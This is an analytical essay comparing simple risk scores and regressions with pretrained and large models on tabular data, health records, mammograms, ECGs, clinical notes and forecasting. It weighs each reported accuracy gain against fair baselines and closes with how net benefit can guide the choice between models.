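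Sivak and colleagues also estimated part of the noise ceiling. They simulated people who acted consistently on their plans, but whose conceptions, miscarriages and contraceptive failures depended partly on chance. In a simulated population like that of the registers, a model given everyone's age, partnership status and plans reached an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.96. The best model on the real data scored 0.59.

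Chance in human reproduction therefore explains only part of the error. The rest could come from missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance, such as a couple separating. Predictions from the registers also can't reach the simulated ceiling, because the registers don't record people's plans. No one knows the best score possible with the facts they do contain.

The register model's mistakes fit what the interviews suggested about later events. It was best at identifying people whose child was born early in 2021, some of whom must already have been pregnant when the records ended, and it missed more of the later births. Possible leakage explains little of this pattern. Statistics Netherlands sometimes inferred from a later birth that two people had been living together, but removing the cases this could affect lowered the winning score only from 0.59 to 0.58.

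Finally, Sivak and colleagues gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra variable. Its F1 score rose from 0.63 to 0.68, but the gain is uncertain because the test included only 395 people. The score did not improve when the predictions came from register data limited to 500,000 people or fewer and to the variables that the survey also had.

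## Do pretrained models beat simple baselines when given the same records?

A pretrained model has learned from other data before it is applied to a particular hospital's or bank's records. This could make it more accurate than a regression or boosted trees even when there are thousands of past cases with known outcomes, or *labels*. Or it might help only when labels are scarce, or only by saving analysts the work of preparing the data. A fair test of what pretraining adds uses only coded records and measurements, because a simple rule can't use free-text notes.

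### How TabPFN reads a table

TabPFN is trained entirely on artificial tables, about 100 million of them, before it is used on real data. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, sends random noise through it, and picks some points in the network as columns and another as the outcome. The program then hides some of the outcomes, and TabPFN learns to predict them.

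Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a patient will be readmitted. It gives TabPFN a table of 800 past patients with their outcomes, plus a row for the new patient with the outcome left blank. The network first relates each cell to the others in its row, such as the patient's blood pressure to her age. It then relates each cell to the same column in other rows, such as her blood pressure to that of past patients. It repeats these steps several times, then outputs a probability for the blank cell. In theory, this probability approximates an average over all the kinds of pattern in the artificial tables TabPFN was pretrained on, with the most weight on those that fit the 800 patients best.

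The artificial tables give TabPFN only good default guesses about how columns relate to outcomes, for example through curves, thresholds or combinations. They contain no facts about medicine or lending.

Using these guesses may not take much computation. Tabular foundation models have 12 to 24 identical layers. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced half the layers in each of eight models with a single linear step, and the median loss was at most 0.002 AUROC. With only one layer left, six of the models lost the most on Monk 2, the test problem whose outcome follows a logical rule. Most real tables apparently contain little structure that needs a deep network. But TabPFN would still be opaque with one layer, because every prediction mixes information from all the training rows.

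### Does TabPFN's lead depend on the amount of data?

On 29 public datasets with at most 10,000 rows, TabPFN scored 0.939 with default settings, and CatBoost, the strongest rival, scored 0.752. These scores are AUROCs that Hollmann and colleagues rescaled so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. If the best method had an AUROC of 0.87 and the worst 0.80, TabPFN's lead of 0.187 would equal 0.013 in ordinary AUROC. Tuning both models reduced the rescaled lead to 0.13, or 0.009 in the same example.

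That version of TabPFN was built for tables of up to 10,000 rows. Version 3.5, from September 2026, accepts a million. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by the company that sells the model, gives Elo ratings on the TabArena benchmark for smaller and larger datasets. The boosted trees in this table were tuned and averaged over several settings.

| Training cases | TabPFN-3.5 | Best boosted trees | Expected wins for TabPFN | Rough AUROCs if the best model has 0.87 |
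|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 10,000 | 1796 | 1372 (LightGBM) | 92% | 0.857 against 0.841 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2293 | 1600 (CatBoost) | 98% | 0.867 against 0.854 |

The last column roughly converts each model's average shortfall in error into AUROC, as for the earlier leaderboard. TabPFN wins more often on the larger datasets, but its AUROC lead is about the same in both groups, and the trees remain close. The tables leave out logistic regression, which was far behind LightGBM on the 2025 leaderboard, so its gap to TabPFN is presumably larger than the trees'.

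Tests on patient data by outside researchers are less favourable to TabPFN. Shaktah and colleagues found version 2.5 slightly behind on most tasks in their own test. They also list 21 earlier clinical comparisons. TabPFN did better in seven, older methods in seven, and the result depended on the task in the other seven.

Cannistraci and Vogt tested TabPFN-3 on two large databases of intensive-care patients. XGBoost scored 0.819 to TabPFN-3's 0.792 on one, and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other. TabPFN-3 led by about 0.015 on diabetes and heart disease datasets. They ran TabPFN-3 once per prediction instead of averaging its usual eight runs, but this probably explains little of its deficit on the intensive-care databases. When Prior Labs cut a faster version from four runs to one, it lost only about 0.002 by the conversion above.

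*Precision vs recall in surgical AI* (2026) compares TabPFN with five older methods, including XGBoost and logistic regression, on six surgical tasks, using data from two hospitals with 67,134 and 6,888 patients. When there were more than 3,000 patients and the outcome affected over 40% of them, TabPFN identified the largest share of the patients who had the outcome. When the outcome affected less than 20%, its positive predictions were correct more often than those of the other methods, but its calibration became noticeably worse. This is a serious weakness because most events doctors want to predict are uncommon.

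Prior Labs' results may differ from these partly because TabArena draws training and test cases from the same pool. A hospital always applies a model to later patients, and often to patients from another site. On a newer benchmark that includes later periods and unseen groups, Prior Labs found that heavily tuned conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on both, and on very large tables. When tables of more than 100,000 rows were excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matched the networks on later periods and unseen groups. None of the three outside tests with new clinical data covers version 3.5 or the "Thinking" mode for large datasets that Prior Labs' *Changelog* lists for November 2026.

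Analysts can also use a tabular foundation model to build a more readable model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) fits one linear rule to TabICLv2's predictions. For each new person, it uses TabICLv2 to find similar past cases and fits a small linear correction to them. The resulting model trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 evaluations. A reader can see how much each fact contributed to a person's score, but everyone gets a slightly different rule, and the choice of similar cases is still opaque.

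### From dated codes to a prediction

A hospital record is a dated list of diagnoses, drugs and test results, and it can run to thousands of lines. The simplest way to turn it into a table is to count each type of entry. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) sorted diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories. They counted each patient's entries in each category over the past year and over all earlier years, which gives 776 columns. Any ordinary model can use these columns, although they don't preserve the order of events within each period.

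A health-record foundation model works directly on the sequence of codes in a patient's record. During pretraining, a network receives part of a patient's history and predicts codes that have been hidden. This requires no labels, so it can use the records of millions of patients. The network learns which illnesses and treatments tend to occur together or follow one another. It can then convert a new patient's history into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and a logistic regression uses the embedding to predict the outcome. CLMBR-T, a widely tested example, has 141 million weights and was pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients.

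A general language model needs the codes in words, so software replaces each one with its official description. Researchers then use the model in one of three ways:

- They ask it directly whether, for example, the patient will die in hospital.
- They fine-tune it, which means adjusting some of its weights on patients with known outcomes.
- They take an embedding from it and fit a logistic regression to that.

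In the third case, only the last step is a plain regression. The model as a whole is still opaque because nobody can tell what the numbers in the embedding stand for.

### With plenty of labels

Many of these comparisons use EHRSHOT, a public benchmark built from Stanford patients' records. Its tasks cover hospital operations (such as long stays and readmissions), abnormal laboratory results, new diagnoses and chest X-ray findings.

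Gao and colleagues compared three approaches on three operational tasks and the prediction of five new diagnoses. The first used code counts with LightGBM or TabPFN, and the second used CLMBR-T's embeddings. In the third, a language model (Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-14B, both small open models from 2024) wrote a summary of the record, and a smaller text model made a prediction from it. With one prediction per patient, made at the earliest possible date, code counts had the best AUROC on five tasks, the summaries on three and CLMBR-T on none. At the latest possible date, code counts were best on four tasks, the summaries on two and CLMBR-T on one, after the researchers dropped one task because its outcome had become too rare.

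This is good evidence that counting codes loses little predictive performance, but it doesn't support simple rules, because LightGBM and TabPFN are both opaque. A tally of wins also doesn't show how large the gaps were.

In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) covered all four groups of tasks. They fitted logistic regressions to embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open model from 2025. With all the labels, Qwen matched CLMBR-T overall and was slightly ahead on laboratory results, new diagnoses and X-ray findings. Within the laboratory group, Qwen was significantly better at predicting low platelets, low sodium and high potassium, while CLMBR-T was significantly better at predicting anaemia and low blood sugar. Combining the Qwen and CLMBR-T embeddings gave better results than either alone, so each must contain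 information that the other lacks. An improved count model was also competitive.

CLMBR-T had an advantage on EHRSHOT because its training data also came from Stanford patients. On records from UK Biobank, a large British research database, Qwen did modestly better than CLMBR-T, partly because CLMBR-T could use only a minority of the British codes. When the researchers limited Qwen to the same codes, its lead shrank but did not disappear.

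*Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data* reports a small difference in the opposite direction. It compares specialised record models with fine-tuned language models, including Mistral and three generations of LLaMA, at predicting heart failure in people with diabetes and at predicting pancreatic cancer. With more than 30,000 patients, the specialised models were ahead by less than 0.01 AUROC. The difference was statistically significant but small enough to count as a match under this report's cut-off.

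These findings conflict less than they seem to. With plenty of labels, specialised and general models were about equally accurate, and neither clearly beat well-prepared counts on EHRSHOT. (Language-model embeddings did not beat a network trained directly on the table in the benchmark of five million operations either.)

### Does it help to know what the codes mean?

A language model that reads "heart attack" instead of the arbitrary code "I21" can use what it learned about heart attacks from its training text. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, November 2026) tested whether this knowledge improves predictions. The study used MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, which it trained on unlabelled patient histories before fine-tuning it on each task. The table shows AUROCs.

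| Model | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on code counts | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| Smaller network trained on codes | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| CLMBR-T, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.762 | 0.915 | 0.762 |
| Mistral, trained on descriptions | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| Mistral, trained on bare codes | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
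| Mistral, asked directly | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |

Mistral clearly beat XGBoost on all four tasks, by 0.033 to 0.081, but the two models did not get the same information. XGBoost received only the number of times each code occurred, which showed that a patient had had a blood test but not whether the result was normal. Removing the measured values from Mistral's input lowered its accuracy on every task. A fairer baseline would have given XGBoost the latest result of each common test.

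Gupta and colleagues' main evidence that language knowledge helps is the comparison between the two trained versions of Mistral. Replacing the descriptions with bare codes lowered the AUROC for death in intensive care from 0.887 to 0.772. Some of this loss probably occurred because Mistral had to learn thousands of new symbols from scratch while most of its weights stayed frozen. The smaller network also read codes and had no language knowledge, yet it scored 0.866. Bare-code Mistral is therefore a weak baseline, and the drop of 0.115 exaggerates how much the descriptions add.

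Comparing Mistral with the smaller network gives a more cautious estimate. Both learned from the same hospital's records, including measured values. Mistral led by 0.021 on three tasks, where the network counts as close, and by 0.010 on readmission, where it counts as a match. Access to the codes' meanings may well explain this lead, but Mistral is also a much larger model.

How researchers supply the knowledge also matters. When Gupta and colleagues initialized the smaller network from a language model's embeddings of the descriptions, it did worse on both tasks that involved predicting death and barely better on the other two.

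### With few labels

Pretraining should help most when labels are scarce, because a regression on hundreds of columns then has few examples to fit. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested models with few labelled patients, Qwen's embeddings still slightly outperformed CLMBR-T's at predicting new diagnoses and X-ray findings in most settings.

The pancreatic cancer task in *Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data* includes a small public group of 3,810 patients, 199 of whom had the cancer. The largest fine-tuned language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, had an AUROC of 0.861, and Med-BERT, a specialised record model, had 0.853, a difference that could easily be chance. Med-BERT did much better, 0.559 against 0.411, on a measure that rewards having few false alarms among the highest-ranked patients. Logistic regressions and small networks trained on embeddings from general language models did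 best on both measures. Qwen3 embeddings gave an AUROC above 0.90, and GPT-OSS 20B embeddings gave the best score on the second measure, 0.66. With so few cancers and several embedding models to choose from, some of this lead may be luck.

A language model can also make predictions with no labels at all. Cao, Chen and Guo (2026), in *EHR-RAG*, did this with GPT-5 on four EHRSHOT tasks. A full record is too long for the model to read at once, so their software retrieves the relevant parts:

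1. It groups the results of each laboratory test and keeps the latest values of the tests that bear on the question.
2. It searches the other entries for relevant ones, favouring the most recent and the earliest.
3. GPT-5 checks whether something important is missing and, if so, triggers another search.
4. The software collects evidence for and against the outcome separately, and GPT-5 weighs the two and answers.

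Cao and colleagues compared GPT-5 with retrieval to logistic regressions on code counts and on CLMBR-T's embeddings. GPT-5 did better in most settings where the regressions were trained on only 1 to 16 labelled patients for each outcome. They report that it was at least comparable even when the regressions were trained on all the labels.

The measure was macro F1, which may be unfair to the regressions. A regression trained on equal numbers of patients with and without a rare outcome will overestimate everyone's risk and flag too many people. An analyst who knows how common the outcome is could correct this without more labels.

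The test groups were also small. For heart attacks, retrieval raised GPT-5's macro F1 from 0.580 to 0.763. The published scores imply that the test had 241 cases and that GPT-5 correctly flagged 11 heart attacks with retrieval, compared with 4 when it read the most recent part of the record instead.

GPT-5 is the newest language model with usable results in any of these studies. Cao and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, but they report identical scores for it and the far smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B, apparently by mistake. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were frontier models around the time of the study, in January 2026, but newer models have since overtaken them. The other studies used open models, most of them small. No study tested a frontier model from late 2026, so Mistral's near-random answers to direct questions are poor evidence of what such a model could do.

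### Less work preparing the data

Pretrained models can save work even when they are no more accurate. According to Prior Labs, users can give TabPFN a raw table with missing values and text categories, without rescaling or filling in anything. It also needs no tuning. On TabArena, TabPFN-3.5 and untuned LightGBM each took about 2 seconds per 1,000 training cases to fit, while LightGBM with its full search over settings took 417 seconds. In Shaktah and colleagues' clinical tests, TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times that of the best established model. Whichever model is used, someone still has to define the outcome and check that each column would be available when the prediction is made.

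Language models save more work on hospital records, because hospitals use different codes for the same thing. One British coding list has 768 codes for types of diabetes other than type 1. Analysts normally have to group such codes by hand before they can count them, and a specialised model can use only the codes in its own vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues could translate 79% of the entries in the Boston records for one such model, CLMBR-T. They found no translation for a set of British general-practice records with more than 241,000 different codes, so they could not run CLMBR-T on it. Their language model needed only the codes' descriptions, and it was the most accurate of the models they tried on the British records.

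Longer computing times offset part of this saving. Hegselmann and colleagues turned the EHRSHOT records into embeddings in minutes with CLMBR-T, but needed many hours with Qwen on the same hardware. Gupta and colleagues used 111 hours of GPU time to train Mistral to predict deaths in intensive care. The trained model then took 0.3 seconds per patient, which is over a thousand times as long as XGBoost but still fast enough for a ward.

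## Where do large models use information a simple rule cannot?

The models in those tests took already coded records as input, so a regression could have used the same columns. An X-ray, a heart trace or a doctor's note has no columns until a person or a program codes it. A large model that processes it directly may gain information that a point score lacks, which can raise the noise ceiling.

But a large model may outperform a simple score because it has a better algorithm or because the score is a weak one, rather than because it uses more information. The same uncertainty arises when lenders adopt new data and machine learning together.

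### Mammograms

Most breast cancer risk scores start from a questionnaire. The Gail, Tyrer-Cuzick and BCSC models use facts such as age and family history, and some versions add breast density, the amount of dense tissue on the X-ray. Mirai, a deep network developed at MIT, uses the X-rays themselves. A screening exam produces four, two of each breast. Mirai converts each X-ray into numbers that describe small regions of tissue, then combines the four sets of numbers into a risk for each of the next five years.

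*Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026) tested Mirai on 12,308 women at the Mayo Clinic, 250 of whom developed breast cancer within five years. Mirai scored 0.71 on a version of the AUROC for events over time, and the three questionnaire models scored between 0.59 and 0.68. *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model* (Arasu, Habel and Achacoso, 2023) reported scores of 0.67 for Mirai and 0.61 for the BCSC model.

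These leads may overstate what the images add, because the questionnaire models were fitted to other populations. Mirai's developers had earlier compared a simpler image network with a regression they fitted to their own patients. The review *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* gives the AUROCs for predicting cancer within five years.

| Model | Information | AUROC |
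|---|---|---|
| Tyrer-Cuzick | Questionnaire | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | Standard risk factors | 0.67 |
| Deep network | Mammogram | 0.68 |
| Deep network | Both | 0.70 |

The network beat Tyrer-Cuzick by 0.06 but the local regression by only 0.01, which counts as a match. Adding the images to the risk factors improved the score by about 0.03. Mirai is a stronger network, so it might beat a local regression by more.

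Mammograms contain information that the usual risk scores miss. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study of 67,019 women in which Mirai scored 0.71 and breast density scored 0.53. Adding density to Mirai made no significant difference. Some of the extra information in the images is probably early signs of existing cancers. According to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, Arasu and colleagues compared several programs on five-year risk, and three that were trained only to detect existing cancers scored 0.63 to 0.65, not far below Mirai.

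A person can also summarize the image as a single number. Radiologists give each mammogram a BI-RADS category for how suspicious it looks. *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared these categories with several models at a Dutch cancer hospital.

| Prediction from | AUROC, 1 year | AUROC, 5 years |
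|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Radiologist's BI-RADS category | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Network, one exam | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Network, up to six exams and medical records | 0.91 | 0.82 |

For the first year, the radiologist's category performed as well as the one-exam network, so most of the lead over the risk factors came from using the X-ray, whether a radiologist or a network read it. The last row shows another large gain, but that network differed from the one above it in both design and input data. About half of the exams came from women who had already had breast cancer, so the figures may not hold for ordinary screening.

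Mirai's probabilities are less reliable than its ranking. In the Mayo Clinic study, it predicted almost 50% more invasive cancers than occurred, while the questionnaire models were well calibrated for invasive cancer. For all breast cancers, including those that have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, its predicted total was about right.

Mirai's advantage over Tyrer-Cuzick also shrinks over longer periods. AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 10-year breast cancer risk* reports a 2026 study by Eriksson and colleagues in which the 10% of women Mirai rated riskiest accounted for 24% of the cancers over the next ten years. For Tyrer-Cuzick the share was 23%. Mirai was built to predict only five years ahead. For a newer image model designed to predict ten years ahead, the share was 33%, and that model used only the four mammogram views and the woman's age, according to epocrates' *AI mammogram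 risk scores outperform existing breast cancer tools* (2026). The 33% figure comes from the Swedish screening project in which Eriksson and colleagues developed the model, but the model's AUROC was about as high in a cohort from Minnesota (0.72) and only slightly lower in one from Atlanta (0.70).

### The difference between two breasts

Mirai is opaque, but much of its performance evidently comes from differences between the left and right breast (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024, *AsymMirai*). When given exams in which the second breast was a mirror image of the first, Mirai rated all of them as low risk, even those with a visible lesion that needed follow-up.

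They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around that idea:

1. It uses the same kind of network as Mirai to convert each view into numbers for small regions of tissue.
2. It compares each region of the left breast with the corresponding region of the right.
3. For each of the two angles, it finds the window with the largest difference. The window covers a twenty-fifth of the image.
4. It averages the two differences to get the risk score.

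| Cancer within | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

AsymMirai achieves about 85% of Mirai's improvement over guessing in one-year predictions and 76% in five-year predictions. The gaps of 0.04 to 0.05 are too large to call the two models close, so Mirai evidently uses information beyond the largest difference.

A radiologist can see which window produced the score. In one false alarm, the software had marked a difference that arose because one image left out a breast implant. In another, the patient was badly positioned. A radiologist who sees this can disregard the score, whereas Mirai's output gives no such warning. (Mirai made the second mistake too, but rated the woman with the implants correctly.)

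The box shows where the breasts differ, but the first step is still opaque because nobody can say exactly what the numbers being compared represent.

Donnelly and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.92 for three-year risk among women in whom the window stayed in nearly the same place from one exam to the next. Only 183 women in this group had enough follow-up, and the researchers looked at several definitions of "the same place", so the result needs testing on new patients.

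### A heart trace

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity and can reveal a heart that pumps too weakly, which doctors normally confirm with an ultrasound scan. *Simple Models vs. Deep Learning in Detecting Low Ejection Fraction from the Electrocardiogram* (Hughes, Somani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of detecting this weakness from an ECG, using about 41,000 Stanford ECGs with matching ultrasound scans.

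| Model | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 measurements | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 555 measurements | 0.92 |
| Deep network | Whole waveform | 0.94 |

ECG machines calculate these measurements automatically, so a model can use them as ready-made variables. The network clearly beat the five-variable regression, but three quarters of its lead could be achieved without the raw waveform. The regression also did better than a standard blood test for heart failure, and the simpler models transferred better to other sites.

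### What notes add

A clinical note can record that a patient seems frail or lives alone when no code does. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) trained the same language models on coded data, on notes, and on both, which provides the clearest evidence of how much notes help prediction. They wrote measurements as text, such as "Heart Rate: 92 bpm", and placed them before the note. The table shows the resulting AUROCs.

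| Outcome | Language model | Coded data | Notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital after intensive care admission | ModernBERT | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Failure of a transplanted kidney within 360 days | ModernBERT | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Failure of a transplanted kidney within 360 days | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Adding notes to the coded data raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 without changing the model. An older network that used both sources scored 0.90 at predicting deaths in hospital, so switching to the newer model added another 0.03.

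For kidney failure, boosted trees scored 0.89 on coded data alone. The language models scored slightly lower than the trees on the same kind of data and 0.01 higher once they had the notes, so any gain came from the notes. Giving the trees a few facts from the notes might have been a simpler way to get it.

Notes mattered more for ambulance patients. DeepSeek-R1 predicted the urgency level the emergency department would assign each patient. Its macro F1 was 0.39 using vital signs and other measurements, 0.51 using the crew's short notes, and 0.56 using both. The notes may have helped because the outcome was a judgement by hospital staff rather than an event, and staff probably respond to the same symptoms as the crew.

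### Notes written before surgery

*The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks* (Alba, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses 84,875 notes from a St. Louis hospital to predict six outcomes after surgery, including death within 30 days, pneumonia and blood clots. It reports that pretrained language models beat older ways of turning words into numbers by up to 0.383 AUROC.

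That figure compares the best language model for deaths, at 0.862, with an older method that scored 0.479, which is no better than guessing. Another older method, GloVe, scored 0.818. The lead over GloVe is 0.044 for deaths, 0.053 for pneumonia and 0.025 for kidney injury. Further training on the hospital's own notes and outcomes added at most a few more hundredths.

*Foundation AI model predicts postoperative risks from clinical notes*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the new model found 39 more patients out of every 100 with a complication than traditional language methods did. That gain is probably measured against the weakest of those methods.

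All these models use the same notes, so the gains come from making better use of the text. The comparison does not show whether the notes contain any information beyond age, diagnosis and type of operation. The notes describe the planned procedure, which hospitals also record as a code, so a regression on such codes would have been the natural baseline.

After a language model had converted the notes into numbers, logistic regression did slightly better on them than boosted trees. The last step could therefore be simple, but as with the embeddings of hospital codes, only that step is readable.

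### Finding infections after surgery

Chakraborty, Tarczy-Hornoch and colleagues used notes to identify which of 29,980 past operations were followed by wound infections (*Automated Identification of Surgical Site Infections From Electronic Medical Records*). Hospitals count these infections to monitor quality, and staff usually have to read the records to count them.

The main measure was the F1 score:

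F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A neural network using only coded data had a precision of 0.76, meaning that 76% of the operations it flagged really had an infection. Its recall was 0.42, meaning that it flagged 42% of the infections. Its F1 was only 0.54 (the study's abstract gives 0.55) because of the low recall.

| Information | How the model read the notes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
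| Coded data | Not used | 0.54 |
| Coded data and notes | Word counts | 0.62 |
| Coded data and notes | Sentences with medical terms | 0.64 |
| Coded data and notes | Summaries by Llama 3 | 0.68 |
| Coded data, notes and daily measurements | Summaries by Llama 3 | 0.70 |

More than half of the gain from 0.54 to 0.68 came from adding the notes as word counts, the crudest method. The language model's summaries scored 0.04 higher than the best alternative when both used the same kind of network for the final classification. An existing system of hand-written rules for notes scored only 0.43.

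Staff using a random forest based on word counts would need to check about 1,280 records to find 90% of the roughly 240 infections in the test set. With the best system, they would need to check about 570.

These results don't show that notes help predict infections, because the notes ran until 90 days after the operation and many of them mention the infection or its treatment. The published confidence intervals are also too narrow, since they seem to reflect only how much results varied between training runs. With 240 infections, sampling error alone makes the recall uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction.

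### One model for any question

A point score predicts one outcome, such as death within 30 days. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained a language model to predict many different outcomes. They split each of 702 intensive-care records at a random moment. Another language model used the notes before that moment to write questions, such as whether the patient would need dialysis during the stay, and the later notes to answer them. This produced 6,900 questions without manual labelling.

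| Model | AUROC | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The same 24.8% risk for every question | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained on these questions | 0.699 | 0.199 |
| GPT-5, untrained on these questions | 0.795 | 0.146 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 0.799 | 0.145 |

Before training, gpt-oss-120b could rank events by likelihood, but its probabilities were no better than giving every question the same risk. Training made it about as good as GPT-5, a much stronger general model when it came out in 2025. With only 500 test questions, the difference between the last two rows is far too small to be meaningful.

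It is unclear how much of the performance comes from reading the patient's notes. Some events are much more common than others in intensive care, so a model could get a fairly good AUROC just by knowing how often each kind occurs. A table of these frequencies would be a useful baseline, as would an ordinary score for the common questions. All three researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs and used its software to train the model.

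### Forecasting one-off events

Some predictions, such as the outcome of a particular election or ceasefire, have no dataset of past cases to fit a regression to. The closest thing to a simple rule is a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, and someone has to decide which events count as similar.

AI systems are now among the best forecasters of such events. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

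Metaculus normally scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where a 20-point lead is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 61% when the other side gives it 50%. A 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1% instead of 50%.

People and bots can both search the news, so the bots probably caught up because the models and the software around them improved, rather than because they got better information. But these contests compare AI with people, so they don't show how far either is ahead of a base rate.

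### Large models that fill in a short score

A hospital or lender can use a large model and a simple rule together. The model reads the image or note and fills in a few named variables, and a short score then turns these into a risk estimate.

*A Clinical Risk Model for Personalized Screening and Prevention of Breast Cancer* describes software that measures density, tiny calcium deposits, and masses in mammograms, as well as the differences between the two breasts in each. A risk model then combines these measurements with the woman's age and, in one version, with facts such as family history and smoking. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* describes a commercial product that also extracts clinically meaningful features first. In one test covered by *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, adding named image features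 raised a regression's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71.

The software that finds the calcium deposits is still opaque, but a radiologist can check the X-ray for them. The 2HELPS2B seizure score has the same structure, except that a trained person fills in the items.

Language models can do the same for notes, and can also help choose the variables. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024), Feng, Kothari and colleagues had a language model propose questions about each record and answer them. A transparent model then made the prediction from a few of the answers. This method beat other readable methods on images, text and tables, and beat opaque models in some settings. A doctor can read the questions and correct a wrong answer, but cannot follow how the language model reached it.

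### Language models that write the rule

A language model can also write the whole rule. In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Koddenbrock and colleagues (2024) asked language models to write decision trees without showing them any training cases. On some small datasets, these trees were more accurate than trees fitted to the data.

Language models are trained on a lot of text about which facts predict illness or default, and that text may contain more information than a few hundred cases do. Their training data may also include some public datasets, which would make their decision trees look better than they are.

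Of the combined designs, only this one has no opaque part when the rule is in use. It may be unclear why a particular question or cut-off was chosen, but anyone can read the tree, test it on local records and apply it without the language model. However, the tree can use only facts that someone has already recorded in table columns.

### Simple trees that pass on hard cases

In a third design, a simple rule decides the clear cases and defers the rest. *Multistage Defer Trees* (Heile and colleagues, 2026) uses simple trees this way, and they decide most cases.

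An invented example shows why using a large model only for the hard cases can work. A small decision tree makes 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 patients, 320 of them in 8,000 clear cases and 680 in the other 2,000. A large model would make 280 mistakes in the clear cases and 480 in the hard ones, or 760 in total. If the tree is used for the clear cases and the large model for the hard ones, the total is 320 + 480 = 800 mistakes. This achieves five sixths of the improvement that the large model would bring if it were used for every patient, while using it for only a fifth of them.

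The design saves little if the large model's advantage is spread evenly over all cases. In the Danish study of early-warning scores, the advantage was concentrated among patients with a high NEWS, who would be easy to identify. In *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Interpretability with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, Tong Wang (2019) tested a similar design on tables and text and found that short rules could replace an opaque model on some cases with little or no loss of accuracy.

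If the deferred cases go to an opaque model, its decisions are still hard to check, and these are the cases in which a doctor or defendant is most likely to want an explanation. These cases could instead go to a person, or to a further test such as an ultrasound scan. When the tree decides a case itself, people can trace the decision through a few questions, including the one that determined whether the tree would decide or defer.

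## When accuracy is close, what else should decide the choice?

A hospital that measures a gap of 0.02 AUROC between a simple rule and a complex model still has to work out what the gap is worth to its patients. Net benefit helps with this, because it counts correct detections and false alarms at the risk threshold where doctors start to act:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p).

TP is the number of people with the outcome whom the model flags, FP is the number of false alarms, n is the total number of people, and p is the threshold. Doctors who act at a risk of 10% are willing to treat nine people without the disease to reach one who has it, so a false alarm counts one ninth (0.1/0.9) as much as a detected case.

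Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and finding one of them is worth nine false alarms. A simple rule finds 80 of them and raises 200 false alarms, so its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.022 = 0.058. A complex model finds 83 with the same number of false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.061. The difference of 0.003 represents three more patients found per 1,000, which is worth as much as avoiding 27 false alarms. Treating nobody and treating everybody both have a net benefit of 0 in this example, so the simple rule provides 95% of the complex model's net benefit.

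The formula leaves out the expense and burden of making the prediction. If the complex model needs an extra blood test for every patient, the hospital has to do 333 tests for each additional patient it finds. That may be worthwhile for a cheap test and a deadly disease, but not for a painful or expensive test.

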